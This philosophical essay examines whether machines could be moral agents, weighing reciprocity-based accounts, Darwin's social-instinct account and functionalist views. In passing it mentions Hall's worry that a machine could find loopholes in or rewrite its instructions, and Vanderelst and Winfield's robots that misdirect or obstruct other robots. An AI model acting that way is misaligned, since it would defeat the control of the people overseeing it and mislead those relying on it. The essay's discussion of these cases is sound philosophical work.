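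This argument for premise 1 is stronger than any the bargain view could give. If holding someone responsible makes sense only when she can take the standpoint in step 4, then a moral agent must understand reciprocity. The argument doesn't depend on whether cooperating with her is profitable.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. A medieval servant might accept his lord's right to command him and feel ashamed when he falls short, yet be shocked by the thought of making the same demands of his lord. He seems able to hold himself responsible without thinking of the two of them as equals. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* raises the related difficulty that duelling in a culture of honour also seems to consist of demands between persons, yet someone who dismisses the charge of being ungentlemanly makes no mistake.

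Darwall answers that anyone who addresses or considers a demand is already committed to an equal authority that underlies differences of rank. Korsgaard gives the example of an officer who offers a soldier an order as a reason, not as a threat. The officer must suppose that they share a point of view from which both can see that a soldier has reason to obey. Even if Darwall is right, the servant may never have recognised the equality he is committed to, and premise 1 requires him to understand it. A defender can reply that he partly understands it, because he knows what he and the other servants can ask of one another, but wrongly thinks that this relation doesn't extend to the people he serves.

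Accountability also differs from payback. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *From the Second Person*, Darwall says that someone who takes revenge wants to humiliate the person who humiliated him and reverse their positions. Someone who holds another person accountable wants her to recognise what she did and hold herself to account for it, and so treats her as an equal. Returning harm for harm is reciprocal, but it can fail to treat the other person as an equal, which is the part of reciprocity that matters on this view.

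Unlike Gauthier's theory, the view also does not exclude infants and people with severe disabilities from moral concern. Darwall says in a later article that being accountable requires the ability to answer demands, but he does not claim that having the authority to make demands requires it. In his 2006 article, he takes it as certain that we owe respect to children, other animals and people with mental disabilities, including respect for their wishes.

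### The capacities that answering takes

Darwall's argument, Korsgaard's account of self-command and Strawson's remarks about guilt together suggest what a being must be able to do in order to answer a demand. It must be able to:

- tell a demand from a threat, by seeing that the speaker is entitled to ask and not just able to punish;
- see itself as one among others, so that it can check whether anyone in its place would have to meet the demand;
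- step back from something it wants and ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason;
- comply because it accepts the demand, even when nobody is watching;
- find itself at fault afterwards, and explain, apologise or make amends;
- make demands of its own and defend them as justified.

Instinct alone supplies none of these. Suppose a dog drops a stolen sausage when its owner shouts. An inherited fear of angry noises would explain that, but the same fear would make the dog drop the sausage for a burglar who shouted because he wanted it himself. The fear does not help the dog distinguish someone with a right to object from someone who is merely loud. A hungry chick's cry gets it fed, but the instinct to cry does not include the thought that its parents owe it food. Instincts can also conflict, as when hunger draws an animal towards a trap and fear holds it back. The stronger instinct prevails,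 but the animal need not have judged it the better reason.

Korsgaard thinks the ability to step back comes from self-consciousness. A person who is aware of what is tempting her to act can ask whether it really gives her a reason, and by answering she lays down a rule for herself. Darwall thinks people discover this ability only when they make and receive demands, but both think it requires much more than fixed reactions. The mutual accountability view therefore supports premise 2.

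Instinct may still contribute something. Strawson calls the reactive attitudes natural human reactions, and something inherited may well make resentment and guilt feel as strong as they do. A machine without instincts doesn't necessarily lack the capacities on the list, since it might conceivably acquire them in another way.

### The bank clerk and the scoring system

Brand and Nannini (2023) try to apply this view to machines in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, which bases the moral case for explainable AI on reciprocity. Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing why an automated system gave a particular answer, for example by listing the entries in a loan application that most lowered the applicant's score.

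Brand and Nannini give the example of a small business owner who asks a bank for a loan and demands that the clerk judge her application on its merits. For her demand to be more than a personal preference, she must accept that the clerk could demand the same if they changed places. The same rule then binds them both, and each can appeal to it. Brand and Nannini infer that the two parties to a duty must be able to share reasons and must be similar enough in their basic makeup to exchange roles. They say that AI will never meet the second requirement because it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as humans do, and because it is not vulnerable, having no concern about death and no feelings of insecurity. They conclude that AI cannot share moral duties with people, though they allow that it is an agent in a weaker sense, taken from Moor, when it does a human agent's work.

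The system's inability to change places could be a fact about its social position, its vulnerability or its cognition. Only a fact about its cognition would support premise 2.

A scoring system cannot apply for a loan, partly because the law does not let it own a business or open an account. A parliament could change that law without changing the system's abilities. Many people in history had no chance of becoming a judge or a creditor, yet they understood what it was to have a claim. Actually exchanging roles cannot be the requirement in any case, since a man who decides claims for maternity pay will never make one but can still treat the claimants fairly or unfairly.

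Brand and Nannini would presumably accept this, since they ask only for a reversal in thought. They would say that the man and the claimant share the basic quality of being human. But if being human is what counts, no machine or intelligent alien could qualify, however well it reasoned. This requirement also fits badly with their statement that a moral duty commits any *rational* being, whatever its role.

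Vulnerability is a better candidate, and it could matter in two ways. First, someone who has never been afraid of anything might not grasp what being refused a loan means to a woman whose shop will close without it. This claim about understanding needs evidence, because people do learn to take account of harms they have never suffered. Second, vulnerability might give a being grounds for complaint. The shop owner can object on her own behalf because the decision matters to her. If nothing matters to the machine, nobody can wrong it, however intelligent it is.

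A machine without interests might still take part in accountability on behalf of others. Darwall distinguishes the authority of a victim, which he compares to a private lawsuit, from the authority that everyone has as a member of the moral community, which he compares to a criminal prosecution. The machine could not bring the first kind of complaint, but it could conceivably bring the second. It might object when a clerk turned down an applicant because of her accent, and it might answer for its own decisions when an applicant objected to them. Strawson imagines someone who has some of the three kinds of moral response and none of the others, and says this would be either "a moral idiot or a saint". A machine that held itself and others to fair treatment but never resented anything done to itself would be closer to the saint.

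That leaves the requirement to share reasons, which does concern cognition. A system's explanation meets this requirement only if the reasons it gives are the ones that affected the decision, and if a good objection from the applicant can change the result. Whether a machine can do this depends on the machine, so the answer for systems in 2023 does not justify the claim that machines can "never" do it.

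Brand and Nannini's practical recommendation still holds despite these objections. They argue that a clerk who approves a score without knowing the reasons for it can tell the applicant only that "the AI said so". He is then no longer acting as someone who can answer her, although he has all the capacities to do so. An explanation of the score lets him judge whether the reasons are good and reject the system's advice if they are not.

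### Faces, remorse and punishment

In *The Turing triage test*, Robert Sparrow imagines having to choose between a machine's continued existence and a human life. A machine passes his test if it would sometimes be reasonable to save the machine. He thinks future machines would probably pass if being a person were just a matter of having certain cognitive capacities, and he treats this as a reason to reject that account of persons. In his view, the concept of a person is tied to responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy, and machines will not pass until they have bodies and faces as expressive as ours. His doubts about machines do not depend on exchanging roles.

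Sparrow (2012), in *Can machines be people?*, allows that our actual reactions to machines may differ from the ones we ought to have. His argument is about what we could seriously mean by saying that we had wronged a machine or that it had wronged us, so it does not appeal to prejudice. A student can say in a seminar that she has wronged a computer, but it is harder to imagine her tearfully confessing this to a friend. It is harder still to say what the computer would have to do to show remorse for wronging her.

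If Sparrow is right, premise 2 misidentifies the obstacle, since a machine could meet every cognitive requirement and still not be a person. But he seems to put too much emphasis on faces. A woman who is paralysed except for her eyelids can apologise by blinking to spell out words, and people can tell that she means it from what she says and what she later does. An engineer could also give a robot a face that crumpled convincingly at every complaint, but that would not be proof of remorse.

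A further difficulty is that a wrongdoer usually loses something by apologising or being punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an objection to military robots that Sparrow developed in an earlier paper. The objection is that if an intelligent weapon caused a wrongful death, there would be nobody to punish, because neither its programmers nor its commanders nor the machine itself would be morally responsible. Part of the worry about the machine is again that it may have nothing to lose. Punishment would then be pointless as a penalty, but the machine might still be able to recognise that it had done wrong and act differently for that reason.

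### Whether people could rightly resent a machine

Strawson's account also suggests a reply in favour of machines. In the master's thesis *Can Morality Be Computed?*, Cross (2015) argues that moral agency develops, as it does when children grow up, and that machines may one day develop far enough for people to feel gratitude and resentment towards them. People would then see those machines as morally responsible. Cross thinks there would be little point in asking whether people ought to see them this way, because people would be unable to feel otherwise.

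Strawson gives Cross some support, since he denies that people could review their whole commitment to the reactive attitudes and decide to give it up. But he thinks they often review particular cases. A man who resents someone for missing an appointment stops when he learns that a motorway accident was the cause, and agrees that his resentment was out of place. People also swear at printers, but their anger doesn't make the printers responsible. Cross could reply that anger at a printer soon fades, whereas resentment of a more advanced machine might last. But it might last only because a company had designed the machine to seem hurtful or kind.

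Children offer a better precedent. Strawson says that parents treat a young child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can already answer for their actions, and that what begins as rehearsal gradually becomes real accountability. Darwall adds that treating children as if they had a standing they do not yet have can help them acquire it. People might reasonably thank and blame a machine on the same terms if it could learn from being addressed in this way. But this would treat the machine as a possible future agent, and would not show that it was already one.

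Suppose a household robot promises to wake Ana for an early train, but lets her sleep because it has started another task. Her resentment includes a demand, so whether it is appropriate depends on whether the robot can understand and respond to that demand. If a technician just adjusts the robot's settings, he is managing it in Strawson's sense. The case is different if her complaint leads the robot to see why the promise mattered, admit that it had no excuse and try to make up for the lost morning. Even then, its apology would be weak evidence that it accepts demands because they are justified if it apologised to everyone who complained. Ana could test this by also blaming it for a morning when she slept through its alarm, and seeing whether it objects.

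## The view that morality grows out of social instincts

Some philosophers and scientists think morality begins with motives that humans share with other animals, and that ideas about what people may ask of one another came later. A woman who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby, for example, does so because she can't bear to hear it cry. She doesn't expect the baby to repay her, and she isn't answering a demand that the baby could justify.

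Darwin gave the classic statement of this view in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He claimed that any animal with marked social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed as far, or nearly as far, as ours. *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (Hale, 2021) explains that Darwin was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who had independently arrived at the theory of natural selection but decided in 1869 that it could not account for human morality. Most of the moral philosophers Darwin had read traced morality to reason, which people generally thought animals lacked. By starting from instinct, he could explain conscience without a gap between humans and other species. He called Kant "a great philosopher looking exclusively into his own mind" in a letter to the writer Frances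 Power Cobbe, who had recommended Kant to him (quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project).

### How an animal would come to have a conscience

Darwin's account has four steps, and the first is sociability. Social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for one another and help one another. Darwin had heard of crows that fed blind companions, and he argues that blind crows are too rare for a special instinct to feed them to have evolved. He also tells of a small monkey in a zoo that was terrified of the baboon it lived with, but when the baboon attacked their keeper, the monkey screamed and bit it. Such sympathy extends only to members of the same group, and even within the group some animals drive out the wounded or gore them to death.

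The second step is memory, which Darwin uses to explain regret. Sympathy is not stronger than hunger, fear or the wish for revenge, and people often give in to these. They regret it afterward, Darwin argues, because the social instincts last longer. Hunger ends with a meal and is hard to recall vividly, whereas people want company and the good opinion of others nearly all the time. A man who stole bread when he was starving later compares a faint memory of hunger with a concern for others that he still feels. The comparison is painful, because any thwarted instinct causes discomfort, so he resolves to act differently. Darwin imagines a swallow that leaves her late brood to starve when the urge to migrate overcomes her. Once she arrives in the south, that urge is gone. If her mind were active enough to keep picturing her chicks dying in the cold, he says, she would feel an agony of remorse.

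The third step is language, which lets members of a group say what they expect of one another. Public opinion then becomes the main guide to conduct, but only because sympathy makes people care what others think. The last step is habit, which strengthens both sympathy and obedience until a person of good character no longer has to struggle to act well.

Darwin's account is weakest in its claim that social instincts outlast other desires. Some grudges outlast friendships, and Darwin concedes that the wish for another man's property may be as persistent as any desire. He also accepts that a man will feel no keen regret if his bad desire, when he recalls it, still seems as strong as his social instincts. Most people would say that this man has as much reason for regret as anyone, so the theory is better at explaining feelings of guilt than at explaining what makes someone guilty.

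Darwin makes little attempt to close that gap. He says that "ought" seems merely to express awareness of a rule of conduct, wherever the rule came from. One of his examples is a second-hand report from a colonial magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man whose wife had died of disease believed he owed it to her to kill a woman of a distant tribe. When the magistrate threatened him with prison, he stayed, but he grew thin and could not rest. Darwin thinks this was remorse, and it may well have been, but it involved no concern for the woman he meant to kill. A person with the kind of conscience Darwin describes can feel bound by a rule without considering whether the people it harms could accept it.

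### Bees, favours and the golden rule

Darwin illustrates this by imagining humans living in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women, he says, would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. They would still have a conscience, because their lasting instincts could conflict with brief ones, but they would feel bound to do different things than we do. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution. Darwin doubted it and pointed out that human societies had practised infanticide too.

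The bee example directly challenges premise 1. A bee could feel bound to kill her brother without considering what he might say about it. If her conscience is enough to make her a moral agent, then understanding reciprocity is not necessary. If it isn't enough, she needs something more, which Sidgwick seems to think a better intellect would add. Darwin says that social instincts, aided by intellect and habit, "naturally lead to the golden rule", which he places at the foundation of morality. This fits awkwardly with the bee example, because the bees' duty serves the hive, while the golden rule would have them consider the brother.

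In chapter 5, Darwin discusses a more ordinary kind of reciprocity while trying to explain how bravery and loyalty first became common. A tribe with many brave and loyal members would defeat other tribes, but within the tribe the bravest men would die young and leave fewer children. Part of his answer is that, as people's foresight improved, they learned that those who help others usually get help in return. He calls this a "low motive", but thinks it could create a habit of helping, which would strengthen sympathy. He considers praise and blame a much more powerful influence. They can move a man to risk his life even when he has no prospect of a return, and his example may inspire others.

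In Darwin's history of morality, the expectation of a return comes after sympathy, and the golden rule comes later still. As a claim about how morality began, premise 1 reverses this order. But the premise is about what a being must be like to count as a moral agent, and Darwin is less opposed to that claim. He defines a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives, and approve or disapprove of them. He sees no reason to think that other animals can do this, which is why we don't call a Newfoundland dog's conduct moral when it pulls a child out of the water.

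He adds that a moral being's impulsive acts also count as moral. A man who jumps into a river to save a stranger has no time to think about what people owe one another, but few would deny him credit because of that. Premise 1 should therefore require a moral agent to understand reciprocity, but not to use that understanding every time she acts.

### A threshold of instinct and a threshold of intellect

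Darwin's account sets two thresholds for morality, social instinct and intellect, and a being can pass either without the other. He thinks dogs have "something very like a conscience", because they will leave food alone when their master is out of the room, which suggests that fear is not their only restraint. But they fall short on intellect if they cannot look back on what they did and judge it. A reasoning machine might have the intellect but lack the instincts. It could keep a perfect record of its actions, predict what people would think of each one and explain why, but have no lasting concern for anyone that would make it troubled by harm it had done. It would then be "below an instinctual level" in the sense of lacking drives.

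Premise 2 concerns only intellect, so excluding this machine on Darwin's grounds requires the further claim that no being can become a moral agent without social instincts. But his famous proposition is only that social instincts and a developed intellect are together enough to produce a conscience. It leaves open whether a conscience could arise in another way.

Darwin describes someone who has no sympathy and strong bad desires as "essentially a bad man". He thinks only fear of punishment and long-term self-interest restrain such a man. We blame bad men for the wrong they do, so Darwin's description suggests that a being without social instincts could be a moral agent, though a dangerous one. But Darwin also explains self-reproach as the pain of a thwarted social instinct. A man without such instincts could be angry with himself for getting caught, but it is hard to see how he could disapprove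 of what he did to his victim.

### An instinct for learning rules

The instincts in Darwin's account are mostly feelings towards others, whereas the "ethical instinct" that Hall proposes is more like a talent for picking up moral codes, as children pick up grammar. The codes vary from place to place within limits set by the brain, and most people follow theirs without being able to state the rules. Hall thinks that people with no suitable code to learn would create one, much as people who share no language develop a pidgin.

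Hall's explanation of how this instinct evolved starts with situations in which everyone does worse if each person does what is best for himself. He adds that our ancestors could not foresee many effects of their actions, so a group that happened to adopt a useful rule would prosper even if nobody knew why it worked. For example, villagers might refuse to fish in spring because they believe the sea is asleep. The ban gives the fish time to spawn, and a clever villager who realizes the story is false and goes fishing will do harm that he doesn't understand. In Hall's phrase, the codes are "smarter than the people". Genes for following the rules and for punishing anyone who breaks them could then spread.

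On this account, someone could return favours all her life without knowing why, just as a native speaker can order her words correctly without knowing the rules. Hall lists some form of the golden rule among the features common to moral codes, but he says a code can subordinate it to rank, so that a king may do what his subjects may not. Learning a code therefore does not guarantee the understanding that premise 1 requires. A defender of the premise can reply that morality differs from grammar because the people a code harms may ask why they should put up with it, whereas nobody has to justify her word order. Hall notes that slavery was common under codes that worked. Someone who had merely absorbed such a code would have no answer for a slave who objected, and might not see that one was needed.

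Hall wrote in 2000 that machines could in principle be given an ethical instinct, but that we don't understand our own moral sense well enough to copy it. He rejects programming machines to treat humans as a special case, since a machine cleverer than its makers could find a loophole or rewrite the instruction. He thinks machines left alone would eventually evolve consciences, but only after many societies of machines had destroyed themselves by fighting.

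Hall compared the moral sense to language, and took computers' slow progress with language as a warning of how hard a moral sense would be to build. Language models have since learned grammar from enormous amounts of text, without a built-in copy of whatever lets a child learn it from far less. Perhaps a machine could learn a moral code in the same way. But the instinct Hall describes is a disposition to obey a code as well as to learn it, and a machine that could describe a code perfectly might still ignore it when it conflicted with the machine's task.

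### Whether the feelings need a living body

Hall does not require a machine with a conscience to feel anything, but Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, doubts that morality is possible without feelings, or that robots could have them. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the biology of mammals. A mammal's body makes it look after itself and avoid pain. The chemistry of attachment extends this care to its young and then to others close to it, so that it feels "anxious and awful" when they are in danger. Approval becomes pleasant and rejection painful, and the animal learns the standards of its group. Sharkey argues that a robot without a living body feels no pain and does not care about itself, so it has no care to extend to others. She also asks how a robot that never felt guilt or regret could reflect on what it had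 done and change.

Two experiments she describes show what such a robot lacks. Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot that used an internal simulation to predict where other robots, standing in for people, were heading. If they were about to fall into a "hole", it blocked their way. When two were in danger at once, it sometimes dithered between them. Darwin describes a dog that hesitates similarly between chasing a hare and obeying its master, but the dog wants to do both, whereas the robot compared outcomes using preferences its programmers had set. In the later experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield used a robot that could see when another was heading for the wrong target and warn it. They then used the same ability to predict what others would do in two new versions, one that got to the right target first and kept the other robot away, and one that sent it the wrong way.

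Sharkey offers biology as a reason for scepticism, not as a proof. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, turns her reasoning into a stricter argument:

1. Explicit moral agency requires emotions such as empathy, shame, regret and resentment.
2. Only something made of living biological material can have these emotions.
3. Robots cannot be made of living biological material.
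4. Therefore, robots cannot have explicit moral agency.

Danaher mainly doubts the second step. He says that living creatures are themselves very complicated biochemical machines, and asks what necessary connection there is between biology and emotion. Sharkey can fairly answer that every being known to have emotions is alive, and that there is little evidence that anyone will ever build a robot with emotions. That supports caution, but it doesn't show that a different material could never produce emotions. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) also argues that moral agency requires physical embodiment and "empathy in action", but presents them as conditions for a machine to become a moral agent. Whether an artificial emotion would also have to be conscious is a separate dispute.

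The first step can also be challenged. Sharkey reports the psychologist Bertram Malle's suggestion that robots may need less empathy than people do. Empathy helps people balance selfish aims against the rules of their group, and a robot need not have selfish aims. This argument is only partly convincing. A hospital robot that had to keep beds free would have no selfish aims, but it might still press a frightened patient to go home too early. Something must make it give weight to her fear. Malle would say that a system of norms could do this without emotion. Sharkey would reply that someone must then foresee every situation in which the norms apply, and the robots she reviewed worked only in very narrow settings.

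### Robots with something at stake

Engineers could also try to give machines the care they lack. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) agree that morality should start from a body, but think that the body could be a robot's. They would give the robot a "physiology" of essential variables and simulated hormones, so that some states would be good for it and others bad. It would feel hope when it expected something good, fear when it expected something bad, frustration when the good thing didn't happen and relief when the bad thing didn't. It would score its overall state by adding hope and relief and subtracting fear and frustration.

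After each event, the value of the robot's new state would be the value of what happened minus the value of what it had expected. If it expected praise worth 3 and received a polite nod worth 1, its new state would be worth −2. If it expected a scolding worth −3 and nothing happened, its new state would be worth +3. Pride, the expectation of praise, and shame, the expectation of blame or punishment, are social versions of hope and fear.

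The robot would learn morality largely by watching. If it saw one child hit another, who then cried out, it would value hitting less, much as if it had done the hitting and seen the result. It would also come to expect trouble from the first child. If it could also judge who caused an event, infer what others are trying to do and find an action that would bring about a given result, it could reproach the first child or step between the two. Balkenius and colleagues say that such robots would be "true moral agents" within the limits of their experience. Their paper is an outline and reports no experiment with a robot that has all these abilities. They also concede that the robot would take its morals from whoever was around it, and that without language it could hardly learn why people object to a flag flown upside down.

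What the robot learns depends on the value it gives to the cry. If its designers made signs of distress count as good, the same learning process would teach it to hit people. This objection isn't decisive, because natural selection set this value in humans, and we don't consider human sympathy fake for that reason. But it does show that the robot's sympathy comes from a design decision and not simply from having a body.

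Their account of shame is more worrying. If shame is only the expectation of blame, a robot that hurts someone in secret has nothing to be ashamed of, and in that respect it resembles Darwin's bad man. Its learned dislike of hitting might still restrain it, but it could dislike the sight of pain without seeing that the victim has a claim. Balkenius and colleagues trace empathy to the ability to see others as similar to oneself, which is a good part of what a robot needs to understand reciprocity. The robot would also have to see that if it objects to being hit, the child can make the same objection to it. They leave that step to a later robot that could use language and learn explicit moral rules.

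### Psychopathy and the difference between knowing and caring

Psychologists can look for people who have the intellect without the feelings. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that clinicians usually assess with a twenty-item checklist, which includes lack of remorse, shallow emotion and impulsiveness. Much of the research on what psychopaths understand uses the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, which most children draw from an early age. Children say that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it, which makes it a moral wrong, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it, which makes it a conventional one.

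In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He told them short stories about children who broke moral or conventional rules, and asked whether each act was acceptable, how serious it was, why it was wrong and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher permitted it. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not distinguish between moral and conventional rules, and they were less likely to mention harm to the victim as the reason an act was wrong. To explain this, Blair proposed that most people inherit a mechanism that checks aggression when they see signs of distress, and that children who lack it would not learn to connect certain rules with the suffering of victims.

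If he is right, caring may be necessary for understanding. Someone who sees "don't hit people" and "don't talk in class" as the same kind of rule has not grasped that a person who is hit has a complaint of her own. The understanding in premise 1 would then require the social instincts Darwin described, and a machine without them might be unable to reach it however well it reasoned.

Blair had expected the psychopaths to say that hitting was acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Instead, they made the opposite mistake and said that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. He suggested that they hoped for release and wanted to show how thoroughly they had learned to respect rules. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. But this is a weaker explanation of the reasons they gave for their answers, because a man who wanted to impress a psychologist would have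 done better to mention the victim. The sample was also very small.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test that was harder to answer strategically. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), they gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts and asked which would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. The prisoners knew in advance how many such acts were on the list, so calling everything wrong would not help. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

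This is better evidence about knowledge than Blair's, but the knowledge is limited. A prisoner could get the right answers by knowing what other people consider wrong, as a visitor can learn which foods a religion forbids without accepting the reason. Neither study asked participants to imagine themselves in someone else's place. A more direct test would start with a man who is furious because a friend has cheated him, and ask him whether the people he has cheated have the same complaint against him. If he agrees that they do but doesn't care, he understands reciprocity, and premise 1 does not exclude him from moral agency. If he can only predict that they would be angry, he knows a fact about other people but doesn't understand that his complaint against his friend also applies to him.

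Even a clear failure on such a test would not show which feeling was missing. Sharkey cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who points out that psychopaths also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment. Prinz thinks moral judgment depends on emotions such as anger and disapproval but does not require empathy. On his view, a lack of fellow feeling would not by itself rule out a robot as a moral agent, but a lack of all emotion would.

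### Autism and concern for reasons

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that the essential moral motive is a concern to act on reasons, which she connects with Kant. Followers of Hume had cited psychopaths as proof that moral agency depends on empathy. Kennett replies that autistic people often have difficulty with empathy too, yet many are conscientious and care a great deal about fairness. In the accounts she draws on, autistic adults who learn that they have hurt someone take that as a reason to act differently. Psychopaths tend not to, and they are often careless about their own future as well, so Kennett concludes that they lack the concern to act on reasons.

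Blair's research gives her some support. In a 1996 study, he found that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, including those who failed standard tests of working out what another person believes. They apparently did not need much skill at inferring what others think to see that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it.

However, Blair took this result to support his own theory, because autistic children could still respond to distress. "Empathy" can mean working out what others feel or being moved by it, and many autistic people have trouble with the first but not the second. If they are moved by suffering once they know about it, they have the sympathy that Darwin's theory requires, and Kennett's example does not count against it. Victoria McGeer raised another difficulty in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008), arguing that some autistic people's moral concern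 may come from a strong emotional need for order. Their motive would then be a feeling, but neither sympathy nor pure respect for reasons.

Kennett's argument is more convincing about how someone can come to understand reciprocity. Suppose an autistic man corrects a colleague in front of a client and doesn't notice that she goes quiet. When a friend tells him she was upset, he realises that he would have wanted to hear about such a mistake in private, so he apologises and makes it a rule. He used reasoning to understand what others might have seen in her face. A machine with poor social intuition could conceivably do the same. But the man already wanted to treat his colleague fairly before he reasoned about it, and neither he nor the people Kennett describes are examples of a mind to which nothing matters.

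## The view that function or social practice, not inner life, makes a moral agent

A machine might be the first mind anyone has met to which nothing matters. It might feel nothing and still keep its word, warn a stranger about a loose step and explain why it did so. Several philosophers think behaving this way would be enough, or nearly enough, to make it a moral agent. Some of them look at what the machine can do, while others look at what people do when they praise and blame, and ask whether a machine could take part in that practice.

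### The standard view

The philosopher Kenneth Himma holds the view that these authors reject. He counts people and dogs as agents because they do things, but not trees, because growing leaves is not doing something. A moral agent must also be accountable for what it does, which Himma thinks requires the two traditional capacities, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Free choice requires at least that the agent itself directly causes its behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he does next.

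Himma breaks knowledge of right and wrong down into four abilities. A moral agent must:

- understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it;
- notice the facts that bring a principle into play, such as a loaded gun pointing at someone's head;
- apply the principle to clear cases, and so see that a rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

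Himma acknowledges that this list does not include consciousness, but he thinks both capacities presuppose it. His plainest reason is that holding a being accountable, through praise or punishment, is rational only if it can feel such things as pride and shame. However, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) report in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that Himma thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and enough like a human being.

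Behdadi and Munthe call this the standard view and name Deborah Johnson as one of its main defenders. Johnson holds that behaviour counts as action only when the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it. She also argues that computers, however independently they come to behave, will still be the products of human decisions, and that any purposes they have will come from their designers. This objection would apply even to a conscious machine.

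Sullins describes a similar argument by Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, which stood for doing good, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. The program determines which it does. A random element could make PERI surprise its programmers, but Bringsjord argues that chance would then determine the result, and PERI still would not have chosen it. Sullins replies that culture, upbringing and brain chemistry shape people's goals too, so the argument would also rule out humans as moral agents.

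He is right that an outside origin alone cannot be the problem. But a woman who grew up among bigots can come to question what they taught her, while PERI cannot question its program. This is a difference in ability, so it would not apply to a machine that could revise the aims its designers gave it.

### An agent at one level and not at another

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, of the University of Oxford, proposed a "mind-less morality" that leaves consciousness out. They thought the standard conditions for moral agency came from looking very closely at one example, the adult human, and that other things share the same general structure when described in less detail. They called the choice of which features to consider a level of abstraction. A bus company can describe a driver by his hours and routes, while his doctor describes him by his blood pressure, and both descriptions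 can be true.

As Behdadi and Munthe summarise the proposal, an agent has to meet three conditions at the chosen level:

- Interactivity: it interacts with its environment.
- Autonomy: it can change itself and what it does without any immediate outside influence.
- Adaptability: the results of its interactions can alter the way it makes those changes.

Philosophers usually mean much more than this by "autonomy", so Behdadi and Munthe prefer to call the middle condition "independence".

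Suppose a clinic uses a program to sort its email into folders. The program tidies its archive when little mail is arriving, and sends junk to a folder that empties every night. Whenever a receptionist moves a message out of the junk folder, the program adjusts the scores it gives to the words in that message. Whether the program is an agent depends on what an observer takes into account.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
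|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morning's sorting and tidying | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A year's sorting, including what changes after each rescue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program itself, with the formula that updates the scores | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The receptionist, who has watched the program for a year, sees its behavior change. The engineer, who can read the program, sees that the formula never changes and only some stored numbers do, so to her the program is doing what it has always done.

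Suppose the program learns to treat misspelt messages as junk, and patients who write poor English stop getting appointments. On Floridi and Sanders's view, as Sullins paraphrases it, we can call an agent's behaviour morally bad if the harm it causes exceeds some threshold of tolerance. At the receptionist's level, then, the program is an agent that has done something bad, even though it had no knowledge or intentions.

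The engineer may object that it is only a program. Floridi and Sanders answer that people are not agents either at a low enough level, because an observer sees only the mechanical operations of their bodies. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the lowest level is always the true one, but it does not show that the receptionist's level is the right one for the program. If we describe Ana only by her nerves and muscles, we lose her reason for apologising to Ben, which we need to know if we want to argue with her. We lose nothing of that kind when we describe the email program by its formula, and we find out how to get the patients their appointments.

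Floridi and Sanders's email program has no idea that anyone has a claim on it, but it does not refute premise 1, because they do not require a moral agent to be a being whom others can hold responsible. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, describes a growing tendency to separate moral agency from responsibility and traces it to their work. Semler (2025), in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, likewise distinguishes beings whose actions can be wrong from beings who can also be responsible for them. Someone could agree with Floridi and Sanders that the program is a source of wrong and still hold that nobody can be responsible for a wrong without understanding reciprocity. Semler herself would not call existing AI systems moral agents even in the weaker sense, because she argues that they have no mental states and so do not act intentionally.

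### A nurse that behaves as if it had duties

Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets more demanding conditions. His robot must be free of anyone's direct control, seem to act on good or bad intentions, and behave as if it were responsible to someone. In his view, a robot that looks after elderly patients would be a moral agent if we could make sense of its conduct only by supposing that it believed it had a duty to care for them. It need not really have this belief, as long as something in its program plays the same role. In 2006 he thought nobody was close to offering such a machine.

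A robot carer that recognises a duty treats the patient as someone with a claim on it. This is only part of understanding reciprocity, because the claim runs in one direction. Suppose the robot asks the night porter to keep the corridor clear so that it can reach its patients quickly, then leaves its own charging trolley there. If it can't see why the porter has grounds to complain, it may know its duty to its patients, but it doesn't understand reciprocity. Sullins thinks a good guide dog deserves praise and may even have some meagre responsibilities, but few people would say the dog sees its claims on its owner and its owner's claims on it as the same kind of claim.

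Sullins's test also depends on how much the observer knows. A visitor may be unable to explain the robot's rounds without talking about duty, but the technician who wrote its timetable can. The visitor's ignorance should not turn the robot into a moral agent. Sullins says we must view the robot from a "reasonable" level of abstraction, but that helps only if we can say what makes a level reasonable. A stricter test would be whether even the technician has to think in terms of duty to predict what the robot will do when, say, a frightened patient refuses her medicine.

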